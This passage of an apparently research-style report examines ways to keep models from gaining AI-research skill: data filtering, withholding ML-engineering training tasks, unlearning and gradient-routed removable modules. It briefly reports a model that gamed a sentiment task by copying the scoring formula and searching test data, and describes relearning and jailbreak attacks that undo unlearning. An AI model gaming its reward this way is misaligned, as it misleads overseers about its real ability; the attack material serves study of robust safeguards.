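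The other 14.925 trillion tokens are not machine learning text. If the filter has a false-positive rate of 1%, it wrongly deletes about 149 billion of them, about twice as many as the machine learning tokens it catches, so only 32% of what it removes is machine learning text. A filter that seems accurate on a balanced set of examples can make mostly wrong deletions when its target is rare.

Changing the threshold trades one error for the other. The rates in this table are invented, but they show how the totals respond.

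| Machine learning text caught | False-positive rate | Machine learning tokens left | Innocent tokens removed | Share of deletions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 15 billion | 15 billion | 80% |
| 95% | 1% | 3.75 billion | 149 billion | 32% |
| 99% | 5% | 0.75 billion | 746 billion | 9% |

Losing 149 billion tokens could be serious, even though it is only 1% of the corpus and O'Brien and colleagues removed a much larger share with little general harm. The filter's mistakes would mostly delete text that resembles machine learning, such as statistics, numerical programming and GPU code. If the corpus had 300 billion tokens of such material and all the errors fell there, the model would lose about half of it.

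The 3.75 billion tokens that the filter misses would be mainly code, forum answers and passing mentions of machine learning, because actual papers are the easiest documents to recognize and the filter would probably catch most of them. The missed text would be as long as 375,000 papers of 10,000 tokens each. Spread across 15 trillion tokens, it would have less effect than the same amount of text in a concentrated round of fine-tuning. However, a developer could accidentally undo that dilution by selecting some of the missed text for mid-training and repeating it many times. The developer would therefore need to filter the mid-training corpus separately, and probably more strictly.

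### Applying the method to machine learning

Labelled papers would be easy to get, since arXiv sorts its papers by subject. But a classifier trained on them would learn what papers look like, and much of the practical knowledge is elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues could ask a model to rewrite biology papers as lectures and exams, but a developer filtering out machine learning would also need examples of training scripts, experiment logs, bug reports and code reviews, and someone would have to decide which of these teach machine learning.

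A blocklist of terms would reliably catch some material, such as documents that mention "backpropagation", a word rarely used outside machine learning, and scripts that import PyTorch. However, many of the field's most common words, such as "training", "loss", "batch", "attention" and "transformer", have other meanings. Deleting every document that contains two of them would remove a lot of writing about sport, insurance and electricity, but leaving them off the list would let informal discussions of machine learning through.

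Code repositories cause a different problem, because a file's purpose can depend on the files around it. Part of a training program may read images from a disk, shuffle them and pass them on in batches without containing any machine learning terms. A classifier that scores each file separately would probably keep that file. One that scores whole repositories might delete it, but would then also delete the repository's installation scripts, user interface and ordinary tests.

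A token filter could hide only the lines that define the network and update its weights. The model would still see the rest of the program, and could perhaps use variable names and the shape of the output to infer the missing lines. Removing a few lines also breaks working code. Rathi and Radford tested their method on prose, so how much this would damage the model's general programming ability is unknown.

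Forums and tutorials are also hard to filter because a useful exchange may be too short to contain two blocklisted terms. For example, someone asks why their training error suddenly became infinite, and someone else replies that the learning rate is too high. This teaches the kind of diagnosis that a researcher needs. Most of the documents that O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange were probably removed by mistake. Their classifier was also trained only on English text, and translation exercises seem to have confused it. A filter for machine learning content would need to handle at least Chinese as well.

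Papers in other sciences contain much of what a filter would remove from the machine learning literature. Astronomers use neural networks to classify galaxies, and doctors use them to read scans. Their papers often explain how they split the data, chose a network and checked the result. A developer could remove all the machine learning papers on arXiv and still leave thousands of descriptions of standard practice. A token filter could in principle remove only the methods, but it would have to detect them in every field's vocabulary.

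### Facts and practical skill

The biology, weapons and medical studies mainly tested factual knowledge, through multiple-choice questions, short answers and text prediction. The protein study tested whether a model had learned statistical patterns in sequences. None of these studies required a model to carry out a long practical task. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier identifies tokens that are about medicine, whereas an ideal filter would remove the tokens that make a model better at medicine, some of which may not look medical.

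Earlier studies found that removing toxic text didn't reliably make models safer. O'Brien and colleagues think the reason may be that filtering suits precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the corpus, but not general tendencies, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

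By this reasoning, a filter could probably keep a model from learning a new training method described in only three papers, but it probably couldn't stop the model from learning to test a program on a small sample before an expensive run. Filtering would probably be better at keeping a model from learning about the latest research than at making it a poor research engineer.

The closest published case involving a practical skill is hacking. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with this material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and its predecessor, K3, solved 33.3%. The new training therefore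 added 57.2 points, and withholding the security data removed only 9.5, about a sixth of the gain.

Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot removed security data from the model's mid-training and reinforcement learning but kept general coding tasks. The model's hacking skill had grown along with its other abilities, without anyone setting out to teach it. This is a worrying precedent, because AI research also depends heavily on general programming. It isn't a full test of pretraining filters, though, because K3.1 Pro was built on K3, whose training had presumably already included plenty of security text. Filtering from the start might have achieved more.

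Filtering out machine learning papers and code would also have been difficult to do cleanly. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a method that marks dangerous passages instead of deleting them. To adapt it from biology to cybersecurity, the researchers had to add ordinary security documents to the training data. Harmless security knowledge was so close to dangerous security knowledge that the model would otherwise have refused too much. Ordinary programming and machine learning programming are probably at least as close.

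Repeating O'Brien and colleagues' experiment with a machine learning filter would be affordable at a small scale, since they did all their pretraining under a computing contract worth $476,000. But a model with 6.9 billion weights is too weak to do research even when trained on unfiltered data, so both versions would probably fail a test like PostTrainBench. A small experiment could compare how well the models answer questions about machine learning or predict the next line of a training script. A developer would have to pretrain a much larger model twice, with and without the filter, to find out whether filtering makes it worse at running experiments.

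## Leaving machine learning engineering tasks out of reinforcement learning

Filtering pretraining text does the least to limit practical skill, much of which a model learns later by attempting tasks in reinforcement learning. Withholding machine learning engineering tasks at that stage is easier than searching trillions of tokens, because the developer built or bought each environment and usually knows what it is for. But the ordinary programming tasks that remain may teach most of the same skills, so withholding might not achieve much.

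### What an environment contains

*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of these environments in detail. The team, at Meta AI, used language models to turn 60 competitions from MLE-bench into 848 smaller, invented ones. In their running example, the model has to judge from an image how badly a road is damaged. A program draws the images, and a hidden rule sets each correct answer from the proportion of edge pixels, with some blur added to make the task harder.

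The model starts with a written description of the task, labeled training images, test images whose labels it never receives, and a sample file showing the answer format. In each turn it can write code, run it and read the output or the error message. It has 20 turns, and no single run may take longer than 90 seconds. It finishes by submitting a file of predictions.

A script then compares the predictions with the hidden labels and adds up a score.

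| What earns points | Points |
|---|---|
| Putting its reasoning inside the required tags | up to 0.1 |
| Producing a valid file of predictions | 0.3 |
| Passing the median threshold | 0.1 |
| Passing the bronze threshold | 0.2 |
| Passing the silver threshold | 0.2 |
| Passing the gold threshold | 0.1 |

The thresholds come from standard methods of increasing complexity, which another program runs on the data beforehand. An attempt with correct tags and a valid file that passes the bronze threshold gets 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.7. If four attempts at the same task score 0.7, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.21, so GRPO gives them advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training excludes the programs' output, which the model didn't write, and any attempt whose code ran over the time limit.

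A general software task also has files, tools and an automatic score, but its tests usually finish in seconds and either pass or fail. A machine learning task rarely has a point at which the work is done. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AceGRPO*, describe it as empirical work, in which the model proposes a change, interprets a noisy result and decides what to try next. Their score rewards this directly. If *s* is the share of human competitors that a submission beats, and *s₀* is the share that the previous version beat, then a valid submission that improves on the previous one earns

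R = (1 − α)s + α(s − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

where α sets how much improvement counts. Going from 70% to 80% closes a third of the remaining gap, whereas going from 20% to 30% closes only an eighth. The model therefore still has a good reason to refine a solution that is already strong.

Each check in a machine learning task also requires training another model, which is slow. The 60 original competitions average about 4.09 million examples each, and Zhou and colleagues found that typical code for them took 196 seconds to run. Eight attempts at one task, with 20 turns each, would need 8.7 hours of running time. The invented competitions have only 50 to 200 examples, so a run takes 14 seconds and the same eight attempts need 38 minutes.

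For a while, cost alone gave developers a reason to leave machine learning engineering tasks out of reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues say that earlier teams mostly trained their models to imitate recorded solutions, or rewarded single steps instead of whole attempts. Cheap synthetic tasks make cost less of an obstacle. They also make a ban on machine learning engineering tasks less reliable, because a team can produce hundreds of them from a few dozen public competitions.

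Slow runs also distort what the model learns. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, point out that when many attempts run in parallel, quick programs return more results. If a model proposes two programs equally often, and one takes a second and the other 100 seconds, training will process about 100 results from the quick one for each result from the slow one. On one text classification task, their model settled on a simple method that ran in under a second and gave worse predictions than slower methods. They corrected for this by multiplying each update by the running time:

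update ∝ Δt · A · ∇ log π(a|s)

Here Δt is the running time of program *a*, A is how much better the program scored than expected, and the last term is the change in the weights that makes the model more likely to write it in situation *s*.

On another task, the model had to find the phrase in a tweet that carries its sentiment, and it learned to do this without machine learning. It copied the scoring formula into its program and searched the test tweets for the phrase that scored best. A developer therefore can't assume that every task labelled machine learning teaches machine learning, and the number of such tasks may be a poor guide to how much research skill a model has picked up.

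### What training on these tasks adds

Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with three billion weights, on each of 12 Kaggle competitions, which took one to three days on eight A100 GPUs. The best programs from these copies beat those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model that had no extra training, by 22% on average. This is a large effect for such a small model, but each copy was tested on the same competition it was trained on, and the researchers left performance on new tasks to future work. They had also picked competitions on which the model could produce a valid solution within 128 tries before training, because otherwise reinforcement learning would have had no valid solutions to reinforce.

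A developer who withholds these tasks needs to know how much training on them improves a model's performance on other problems. In *ML-Agent*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on nine tasks and tested it on ten new ones. Both 2026 studies also tested models on competitions outside the training set.

| Study | Model | Training tasks | New tasks | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
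| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 9 | 10 | Average improvement on a starter script | about 0% | 16% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 848 | 22 | Share of tasks with a medal | 13.6% | 22.7% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 848 | 22 | Share of tasks with a medal | 18.2% | 22.7% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3-30B | 848 | 22 | Share of tasks with a medal | 13.6% | 27.3% |
| Cai and colleagues | Qwen3-30B | 134 | 22 | Share of tasks with a medal | 27.3% | 51.5% |

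A medal means a score that would have earned at least bronze against the human competitors on Kaggle. The two rows for Qwen3-30B aren't comparable, because the teams used different model versions, software and time limits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won medals on 31.8% of the tasks in Zhou and colleagues' setup and 60.6% in Cai and colleagues'.

Liu and colleagues report that the gain on new tasks grew from nearly nothing to 3%, 6% and 16% as they trained on three, six and nine tasks. Withholding even a few tasks would matter if this held generally, but the 16% depends heavily on two of the ten test tasks: one about whales, which improved by 73%, and one about removing noise, which improved by 52%. The other eight improved by about 4% on average.

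Before the reinforcement learning in that study, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 10,000 recorded attempts by another model, GPT-4o-mini. When they skipped this step and started from the standard chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, the model improved scripts by 13% on the tasks it had trained on but made them 12% worse on the new tasks. A developer who removed the machine learning environments but kept recordings of other models working on such problems would therefore leave in an important part of the training.

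The medal rates that Zhou and colleagues measured sound better than they are, because each of the 22 tasks counts for 4.5 percentage points. The 8B model went from three medals to five, the 14B model from four to five, and the 30B model from three to six. The gains also varied with the software around the model. The 30B model won three medals in a program called AIDE both before and after training, but went from four to six in another, AIRA. On a separate set of 62 competitions, its average standing against human competitors rose from 29.1 to 38.6 out of 100 in one program and from 26.0 to 28.7 in AIDE. The results improved fairly consistently, so the model probably learned something it could use elsewhere.

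Cai and colleagues report the strongest result. After training, their model won between eleven and twelve medals, up from six, averaged over three runs with 12 hours for each task. Some of the gain came from better reliability. The average number of steps the model needed to produce its first valid submission fell from 18.5 to 3.7, an improvement that general programming practice might well have produced. But the share of valid submissions rose only from 85% to 100%, while medals as a share of valid submissions rose from 32% to 52%, so most of the gain came from better solutions.

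The training method mattered about as much as the tasks. With ordinary GRPO, the same model reached only 34.9%, achieving a little under a third of the full gain. Cai and colleagues got the rest by saving the result of every run, including failures, as a new starting point, and by choosing starting points where the model's scores varied and could still rise. How much a developer gives up by withholding machine learning tasks therefore depends on how effectively it would have trained on them.

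These studies compare a model before and after extra training on machine learning tasks, which doesn't measure how much withholding those tasks would reduce its ability. A developer who drops them will use the computing power for something else, probably more general programming, so the right comparison is with a model that had the same amount of training on software tasks. If that training would have raised the score of Cai and colleagues' model from 27% to 45%, withholding would lower the final score by about 6 points rather than 24.

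That experiment would take fairly little compute. Cai and colleagues trained for 400 steps, with eight tasks per step and eight attempts at each task, or 25,600 attempts in all. Another team could repeat the run from the same starting model with software tasks in place of the competitions. The team would also need a better final test, because Kaggle competitions are only loosely related to building language models, and a model that is good at classifying road damage may be unable to post-train a language model. Of Zhou and colleagues' synthetic tasks, 49% involve images, 25% tables and 10% text.

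### Moonshot's removal of hacking tasks

In the closest real case of this measure, Moonshot removed security material from the mid-training and reinforcement learning of K3.1 Pro. The company's launch post on the Kimi blog describes the model as a version of K3 with much more post-training, including joint reinforcement learning in hundreds of subject areas.

According to Maier, Moonshot measured the effect with a test that gives the model a short hint and the source code and compiled version of a real program, such as the Linux kernel, that has a recently disclosed flaw. The program's usual defences are switched on. The model succeeds if, within three attempts, it makes the program run code that the model has chosen. The scores were 90.5% with the security material, 81.0% without it and 33.3% for K3.

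The share of the improvement over K3 that survived is

(81.0 − 33.3) / (90.5 − 33.3) = 47.7 / 57.2 ≈ 0.83

About 83% of the gain remained, but the failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19.0%. Which figure is more useful depends on the work. For a single task that someone can retry, an 81% success rate is nearly as good as 90.5%. For a job that needs ten such steps in a row, with no chance to fix a mistake, the model with a 90.5% success rate would finish 37% of the time (0.905¹⁰) and the model with an 81% rate would finish 12% of the time (0.81¹⁰). AI research is somewhere in between, because researchers can repeat most steps but may not notice that one has gone wrong.

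The removal was enough for Moonshot's purpose. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company doesn't want open weights to push the frontier of hacking ability. Constantin reports that, by Moonshot's count, a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test, so withholding moved K3.1 Pro from ahead of that model to behind it. An effect of this size might be useful to a company that wanted to stay just behind its competitors in AI research, but it would do little for one that wanted to hold research ability at a fixed level.

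Removing the material doesn't seem to have badly damaged the model's ordinary programming ability. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. On Moonshot's own test of long coding projects, it scored 61.2%, compared with 56.0% for K3. Reports of the release give no coding scores for the version that kept the security material, so removing it may still have slightly reduced coding ability.

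The company's explanation for the growth in hacking ability is harder to reconcile with the result. In Maier's account, Moonshot traced the growth to the security text and tasks that it later removed, and the skill had come along with broad coding data. If that text and those tasks were the main cause, removing them should have eliminated much more than a sixth of the gain. Either the filter missed a lot of security material, or general coding and debugging practice carried over to hacking. This carryover seems likely to explain much of the remaining gain, because finding a way to exploit a flaw involves reading unfamiliar code, working out why a program crashes and trying again, all of which the model practised on the coding tasks that Moonshot kept.

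### What this predicts for AI research

The same argument applies to AI research, perhaps more strongly. Much of the work is programming, and models can practise experimenting on tasks that aren't labelled as machine learning. The launch post describes a long project in which K3.1 Pro tried to make a simulated human body walk. The model analysed experiments, adjusted a walking controller and looked for the cause when changes to the reward had no effect. By the end, the figure could walk for 11.2 seconds instead of collapsing almost at once. A developer might classify a training task like this as simulation or biomechanics and keep it, although it exercises many of the skills that a ban on machine learning tasks is meant to withhold.

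There are also reasons to expect withholding to work better for AI research than it did for hacking. K3.1 Pro inherited K3's knowledge of security, but a developer could also filter machine learning text out of pretraining. Ordinary coding skills also transfer well to exploit tasks, because the program either runs the attacker's code or doesn't. Research results are noisier, and a model trained only on pass-or-fail tests may get little practice in judging whether a small improvement is real. The hint in Moonshot's test also reduces how much the model has to search for an approach, which is one of the harder parts of research.

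Moonshot removed material at two stages, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of leaving tasks out of reinforcement learning. If neither removal helped the model to hack, leaving out the tasks alone lowered the score by at most 9.5 points and may have lowered it much less. Maier notes that the launch post gives no information about the training data, so outsiders can't tell how much security material there was or how much of it the filter left in. An 83% survival rate would be strong evidence of transfer if the filter was thorough, but very weak evidence if it was careless.

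The test has weaknesses. Moonshot hasn't published it, and the scores suggest that it may be small. The four known scores exactly match 7, 17, 18 and 19 tasks solved out of 21. A larger test could produce the same percentages, but if there were 21 tasks, withholding lowered the model's score by only two tasks, which could easily be due to chance.

Scores near the top of a scale can also hide a difference in ability, because a model that solves 90.5% of a test has only a few hard tasks left to improve on. One way to adjust for this is to compare odds of success, as the British and American government institutes that test AI models do when they chart hacking ability over time. The odds were about 9.5 to 1 for the unfiltered version, 4.3 to 1 for the released model, and 0.5 to 1 for K3. On a logarithmic scale, the released model kept about 73% of the improvement instead of 83%. The adjustment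 depends on the accuracy of the original scores, but it suggests that 83% may be too high.

Some outside evidence also suggests that K3 is weak. In a joint assessment from July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested K3 on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. K3 never succeeded in running its own code, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models reached step 28.5. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, which demand the same final result, so Moonshot's test is probably easier, and K3.1 Pro's 81% doesn't show that it had caught up with the best models.

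K3 may itself be an example of accidental withholding. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could explain why K3 was strong in general but weak at hacking. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming and very little hacking. If that is right, a model can learn to code well from another model's answers without learning a closely related skill that those answers leave out. Anthropic's classifiers for frontier model development could then leave models trained this way with a similar gap in AI research.

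The hypothesis rests on an allegation, and K3's poor scores could be explained more simply by the model being some months behind the best closed ones. The Decoder also reports that the British institute had estimated open models to be four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking, and that K3 fits this pattern. Even if the distillation story is true, the gap closed quickly. K3.1 Pro came out about three months after K3 and solved 81% of Moonshot's tasks, supposedly without the security material. A gap in copied training data may slow a developer only until it can afford large-scale reinforcement learning of its own.

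## Unlearning AI-development knowledge, or confining it to removable parts of the model

A developer who has already trained a model on machine learning text can try to remove that knowledge. Unlearning does this with a short round of further training, which takes far less compute than a new pretraining run. Knowledge localization requires more planning because the developer must pretrain the model so that knowledge of a subject collects in certain weights, and then delete those weights. The published experiments target other subjects, mainly biology, medicine and hacking. The experiment closest to AI research used a rare programming language.

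### An objective with two terms

Most unlearning methods need two collections of text. The forget set covers the target domain, and the retain set represents everything the model should keep. Training then minimizes

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget is low when the model performs badly on the forget set, L_retain is low when it performs as well as before on the retain set, and α sets the balance between them. If α is too small, the model gets worse at everything, and if it is too large, the model forgets very little. The simplest method, gradient ascent, uses the ordinary prediction error with its sign reversed as the forget term, so that training makes the error larger.

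RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) became the standard method for comparison. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it along with the biology test that O'Brien and colleagues later used for their filter. RMU works on a model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token and passes to the next layer. It picks one layer and a random direction **u**, and sets

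L_forget = average of ‖h_new(t) − c·**u**‖² over the tokens t of the forget set

L_retain = average of ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖² over the tokens t of the retain set

where h_old(t) stands for the original model's activations, h_new(t) for those of the model in training, and c for the size of the target. The forget term pushes the activations for every dangerous token towards the same large, meaningless values, which later layers have trouble using. The retain term holds the activations for harmless text where they were. Only three layers change, which keeps the method cheap.

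RMU cut the biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open model, from 63.7% to 31.2% and its hacking score from 44.0% to 28.2%. Guessing would score 25% on either test. The model's general knowledge score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. RMU removed about 84% of the biology score above chance, while O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed about half. The comparison is rough because the models were different, but unlearning looked at least as good as filtering on these tests.

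The damage to neighbouring subjects was worse. Zephyr kept its knowledge of college biology and computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues attribute this to the retain set, which consisted of Wikipedia text. They had also collected harmless biology and security text to use as a retain set, but RMU worked less well when the retain set resembled the forget set, because the model relearned the material it was meant to forget. They didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

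### What retraining brings back

Li and colleagues thought the removal was robust, based on two tests, neither of which changed the model's weights. Simple classifiers trained on the model's activations could hardly recover the answers, and an automated search for a jailbreak prompt failed after 2,500 steps, though it had broken the original model in fewer than 50.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test for whether unlearned information is still in a model's weights. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* explains that they take a set of unrelated facts the model should have unlearned, fine-tune it on some of them, and ask about the others. Learning one fact can't teach the model an unrelated one, so if it can now answer correctly about the others, those facts were still in the weights. *Modular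 Pretraining Enables Access Control* cites their work as evidence that a few examples can quickly restore unlearned knowledge.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much data a model needs to relearn a removed subject. They trained small models, with 254 million weights, on Wikipedia and removed biology in several ways. They then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as an untouched model did. The model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million biology tokens. The model whose training data was filtered to remove only biology articles needed 85 million, and the one with a stricter filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science needed 92 million. The corpus contained about 137 million biology tokens, so the filtered models needed most of that amount to relearn the subject,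 while the RMU model needed about a tenth.

Unlearned knowledge may be easy to relearn because unlearning changes the model too little. Siddiqui et al. (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, found that the distance between a model's weights before and after unlearning helps to predict how well it resists relearning. A model retrained from scratch without the data to be forgotten stayed at 50% accuracy under the same relearning attack. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes the problem to existing methods mostly altering the dominant components of the model's activations, because fine-tuning easily reverses those changes. A method that targets the minor components resisted relearning better on biology and hacking.

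*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on harmless text can restore forgotten material even when the two don't overlap, mainly because their syntax is similar. This would complicate unlearning AI research knowledge, because training scripts have the same syntax as other Python programs. A developer who removed machine learning knowledge from a model and then trained it on ordinary coding exercises might accidentally restore some of that knowledge.

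Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some recovery tests give the model so much new information that they may be reteaching the subject rather than revealing what the model retained. This is a fair criticism of tests that fine-tune on the forget set and look only at the score afterwards. It applies less to Deeb and Roger, who tested models on facts that weren't in the fine-tuning text, or to Shilov and colleagues, who gave filtered and unlearned models the same kind of new text and found a sevenfold difference.

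Newer methods have narrowed the gap in some tests. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), the researchers changed how training updates the weights, then fine-tuned the models on a tenth of the forget set. Their best combination stayed close to a model that had never trained on the forgotten material. *BLADE* (2026) describes a method that beat seven others on one set of questions, but its unlearning still weakened when the researchers fine-tuned the model for one pass over the whole forget set. A frontier developer would also have that data.

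### Giving a subject its own weights

In a 2023 comment on scasper's post about unlearning, RogerDearnaley suggested controls that could switch a category of behaviour on or off for each query. Gradient routing is one way to build them. Training uses gradients to calculate how to change each weight to reduce the prediction error. Normally every text changes every weight, but gradient routing lets the developer choose which weights each text can change.

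In each layer of a model, Shilov and colleagues reserved for biology one of the 32 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 other hidden units. Text labelled as biology could change only the weights in these reserved parts. The model processed some of the other text with the reserved weights switched off, so that it learned to work without them, and the remaining text could change all the weights. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. Relearning biology then took 92 million tokens, as many as after strict filtering. The method needed about 5% to 6% more computing power for the same general performance.

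GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), developed by the research company AE Studio with Anthropic, handles several subjects in one model. It adds a group of extra neurons, called a module, to each layer for each subject. In the main experiments with real data, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The output of this part of the layer is

h_out = E₀(h_in) + m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + m₃E₃(h_in) + m₄E₄(h_in)

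Here h_in is the layer's input, E₀ the general neurons, and E₁ to E₄ the four modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off.

Suppose that the model is training on virology, which is subject 1. It uses both the general neurons and the virology module to predict the text. The update, leaving out the details of the optimizer, is

θ₁ ← θ₁ − η∇ℓ  (virology module)

θ₀ ← θ₀ − b·η∇ℓ  (general weights)

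where θ stands for the weights, η for the learning rate and ∇ℓ for the gradient of the prediction error with respect to those weights. The other three modules don't change. If b is 0, the general weights are frozen and only the virology module learns. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes this strict version, but in the experiments with real data b was 0 only half the time, at random, and otherwise 1.

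A smaller experiment on children's stories, in which some topics had their own modules, shows the reason for this compromise. Freezing the general weights on text about those topics improved the removal but prevented the rest of the model from learning useful things from the same text. The researchers scored each model by its compute ratio, where 0.9 means that the model predicts a kind of text as well as an ordinary model did 90% of the way through its training. When they always froze the general weights on this text, the ratio was 0.90 for general stories and 0.69 for deleted topics. When they never did, the ratios were 0.97 and 0.89.

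Batches of general text always update the general weights. In a fifth of these batches, the program also switches on one module at random so that the model works well with or without it.

After training, the developer can turn each of the four modules on or off, so one pretraining run gives 16 configurations. Data filtering would need a separate run for each. The researchers tested six configurations: no modules, each module alone, and all four together. Virology performance was the same with all four on as with only the virology module on, so the other ten configurations would probably work too.

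### From 50 million to 5 billion weights

In the test on real data, the researchers trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens for each special subject. They removed Lisp from the general code and used it to represent a niche or private codebase. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering that subject out of the training data, and had little effect on general text prediction. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens of each deleted subject. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did. A model treated with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains the model to guess randomly on the material it should forget, recovered most of what it had lost.

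GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training text had no labels. The compute ratio on deleted subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering (lower means better removal). With filtering, unlabelled virology gets through as ordinary text, and the whole model learns from it. With GRAM, a module that has begun to specialize in virology also seems to absorb most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology. Shilov and colleagues measured this effect in a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. After they deleted the Spanish weights, the rest of the model had learned only as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000, which is less than 1% as many.

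This tolerance for missing labels may be GRAM's most useful feature for confining AI research knowledge, since a classifier for machine learning text would probably miss a lot of it. But the researchers removed labels at random, so the labelled half was representative of the whole. If a classifier labelled mostly papers, the module might specialize in academic writing and absorb little of the practical knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* lists non-random labelling errors as an open question.

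The researchers also trained GRAM models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, on 1 billion to 99 billion tokens. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and larger models fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size on the deleted subjects. But the larger models were still better at those subjects than the smaller ones. Deleting a machine learning module from each new model therefore might not hold research ability at a fixed level. That ability might keep rising as models grow, even if each one stayed well behind an unrestricted model of the same size.

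Larger models also recovered less under fine-tuning, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The attack used half a million tokens at every model size, even as the training data grew about a hundredfold. Each model with 2 billion weights or more also had only one run.

All these scores measure how well the model predicts text, not whether it can carry out a task. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. The researchers also don't know whether the separation would survive post-training. This is a serious gap for AI research, because models learn much of the practical skill during reinforcement learning. If the developer updated all the weights at that stage, the general part of the model could learn new research skills. Routing the updates from machine learning tasks into the module might prevent some of this, but ordinary coding tasks would still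 train the general weights.

### Training against a subject from the start

Filtering leaves a model ignorant of a subject but does nothing to make the subject harder to learn later. In *DETER*, two researchers at the Swiss university EPFL added active suppression. They ranked web documents by medical content and removed the top 20% of the corpus. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the remaining text, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the most medical documents, which came from the top 5%. In simplified form, this step is

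θ ← θ + c·η∇ℓ(θ; D_F)

where D_F is the set of medical documents and c is the strength of the suppression, usually 5 but 3 for the largest model. The plus sign makes this gradient ascent, which often damages a finished model. Here ordinary training continues between the suppression steps and can repair general abilities.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from the PubMed database until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. These are the results for the largest models, which have about 1 billion weights.

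| Method | Medical tokens needed | Compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Document filtering with suppression (DETER) | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

RMU looks better here than in Shilov and colleagues' experiment because the researchers applied it to a model that had been trained without the medical text. The advantage of suppression over filtering grew with model size, from about 3 times for a model with 113 million weights to 20 times for the largest. Most of the loss in performance was in medicine. Performance in biology fell somewhat, but not much more than with filtering alone.

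Even with the twentyfold increase, relearning took only 2.09 million tokens, equivalent to about 200 papers of 10,000 tokens each, or 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. If the same percentage applied to a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, relearning would take 1.5 billion tokens. In the earlier worked example, that corpus contained 75 billion tokens of machine learning text, so a developer that had kept the filtered text would have 50 times as much as it needed. This estimate extrapolates to a corpus about 700 times larger, and a model that matches an unfiltered model's text prediction may not have recovered every medical skill. After a longer attack, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the filtered model, but as well as the token-filtered model.

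Suppression would also make labelling mistakes more harmful. If a filter wrongly removes an ordinary numerical program, the model misses one useful example, but if the developer then uses that program for suppression, training makes the model worse at predicting it. Using only the documents with the highest classifier scores would reduce this risk, but for machine learning those would mostly be papers. The researchers didn't test how classifier errors affect their method.

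### A forget set for AI research

Li and colleagues built their biology forget set from the papers their test questions were based on, and their hacking set from relevant passages on the code-sharing site GitHub. A forget set for AI research would need the same range of material as the training examples for a machine learning filter, including papers, scripts and bug reports, plus recordings of AI agents working on machine learning tasks.

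The retain set would have to include the harmless material closest to AI development, such as statistics, numerical programming, data analysis from other sciences and ordinary debugging. Otherwise the model could lose this knowledge too, as Zephyr lost knowledge of introductory virology.

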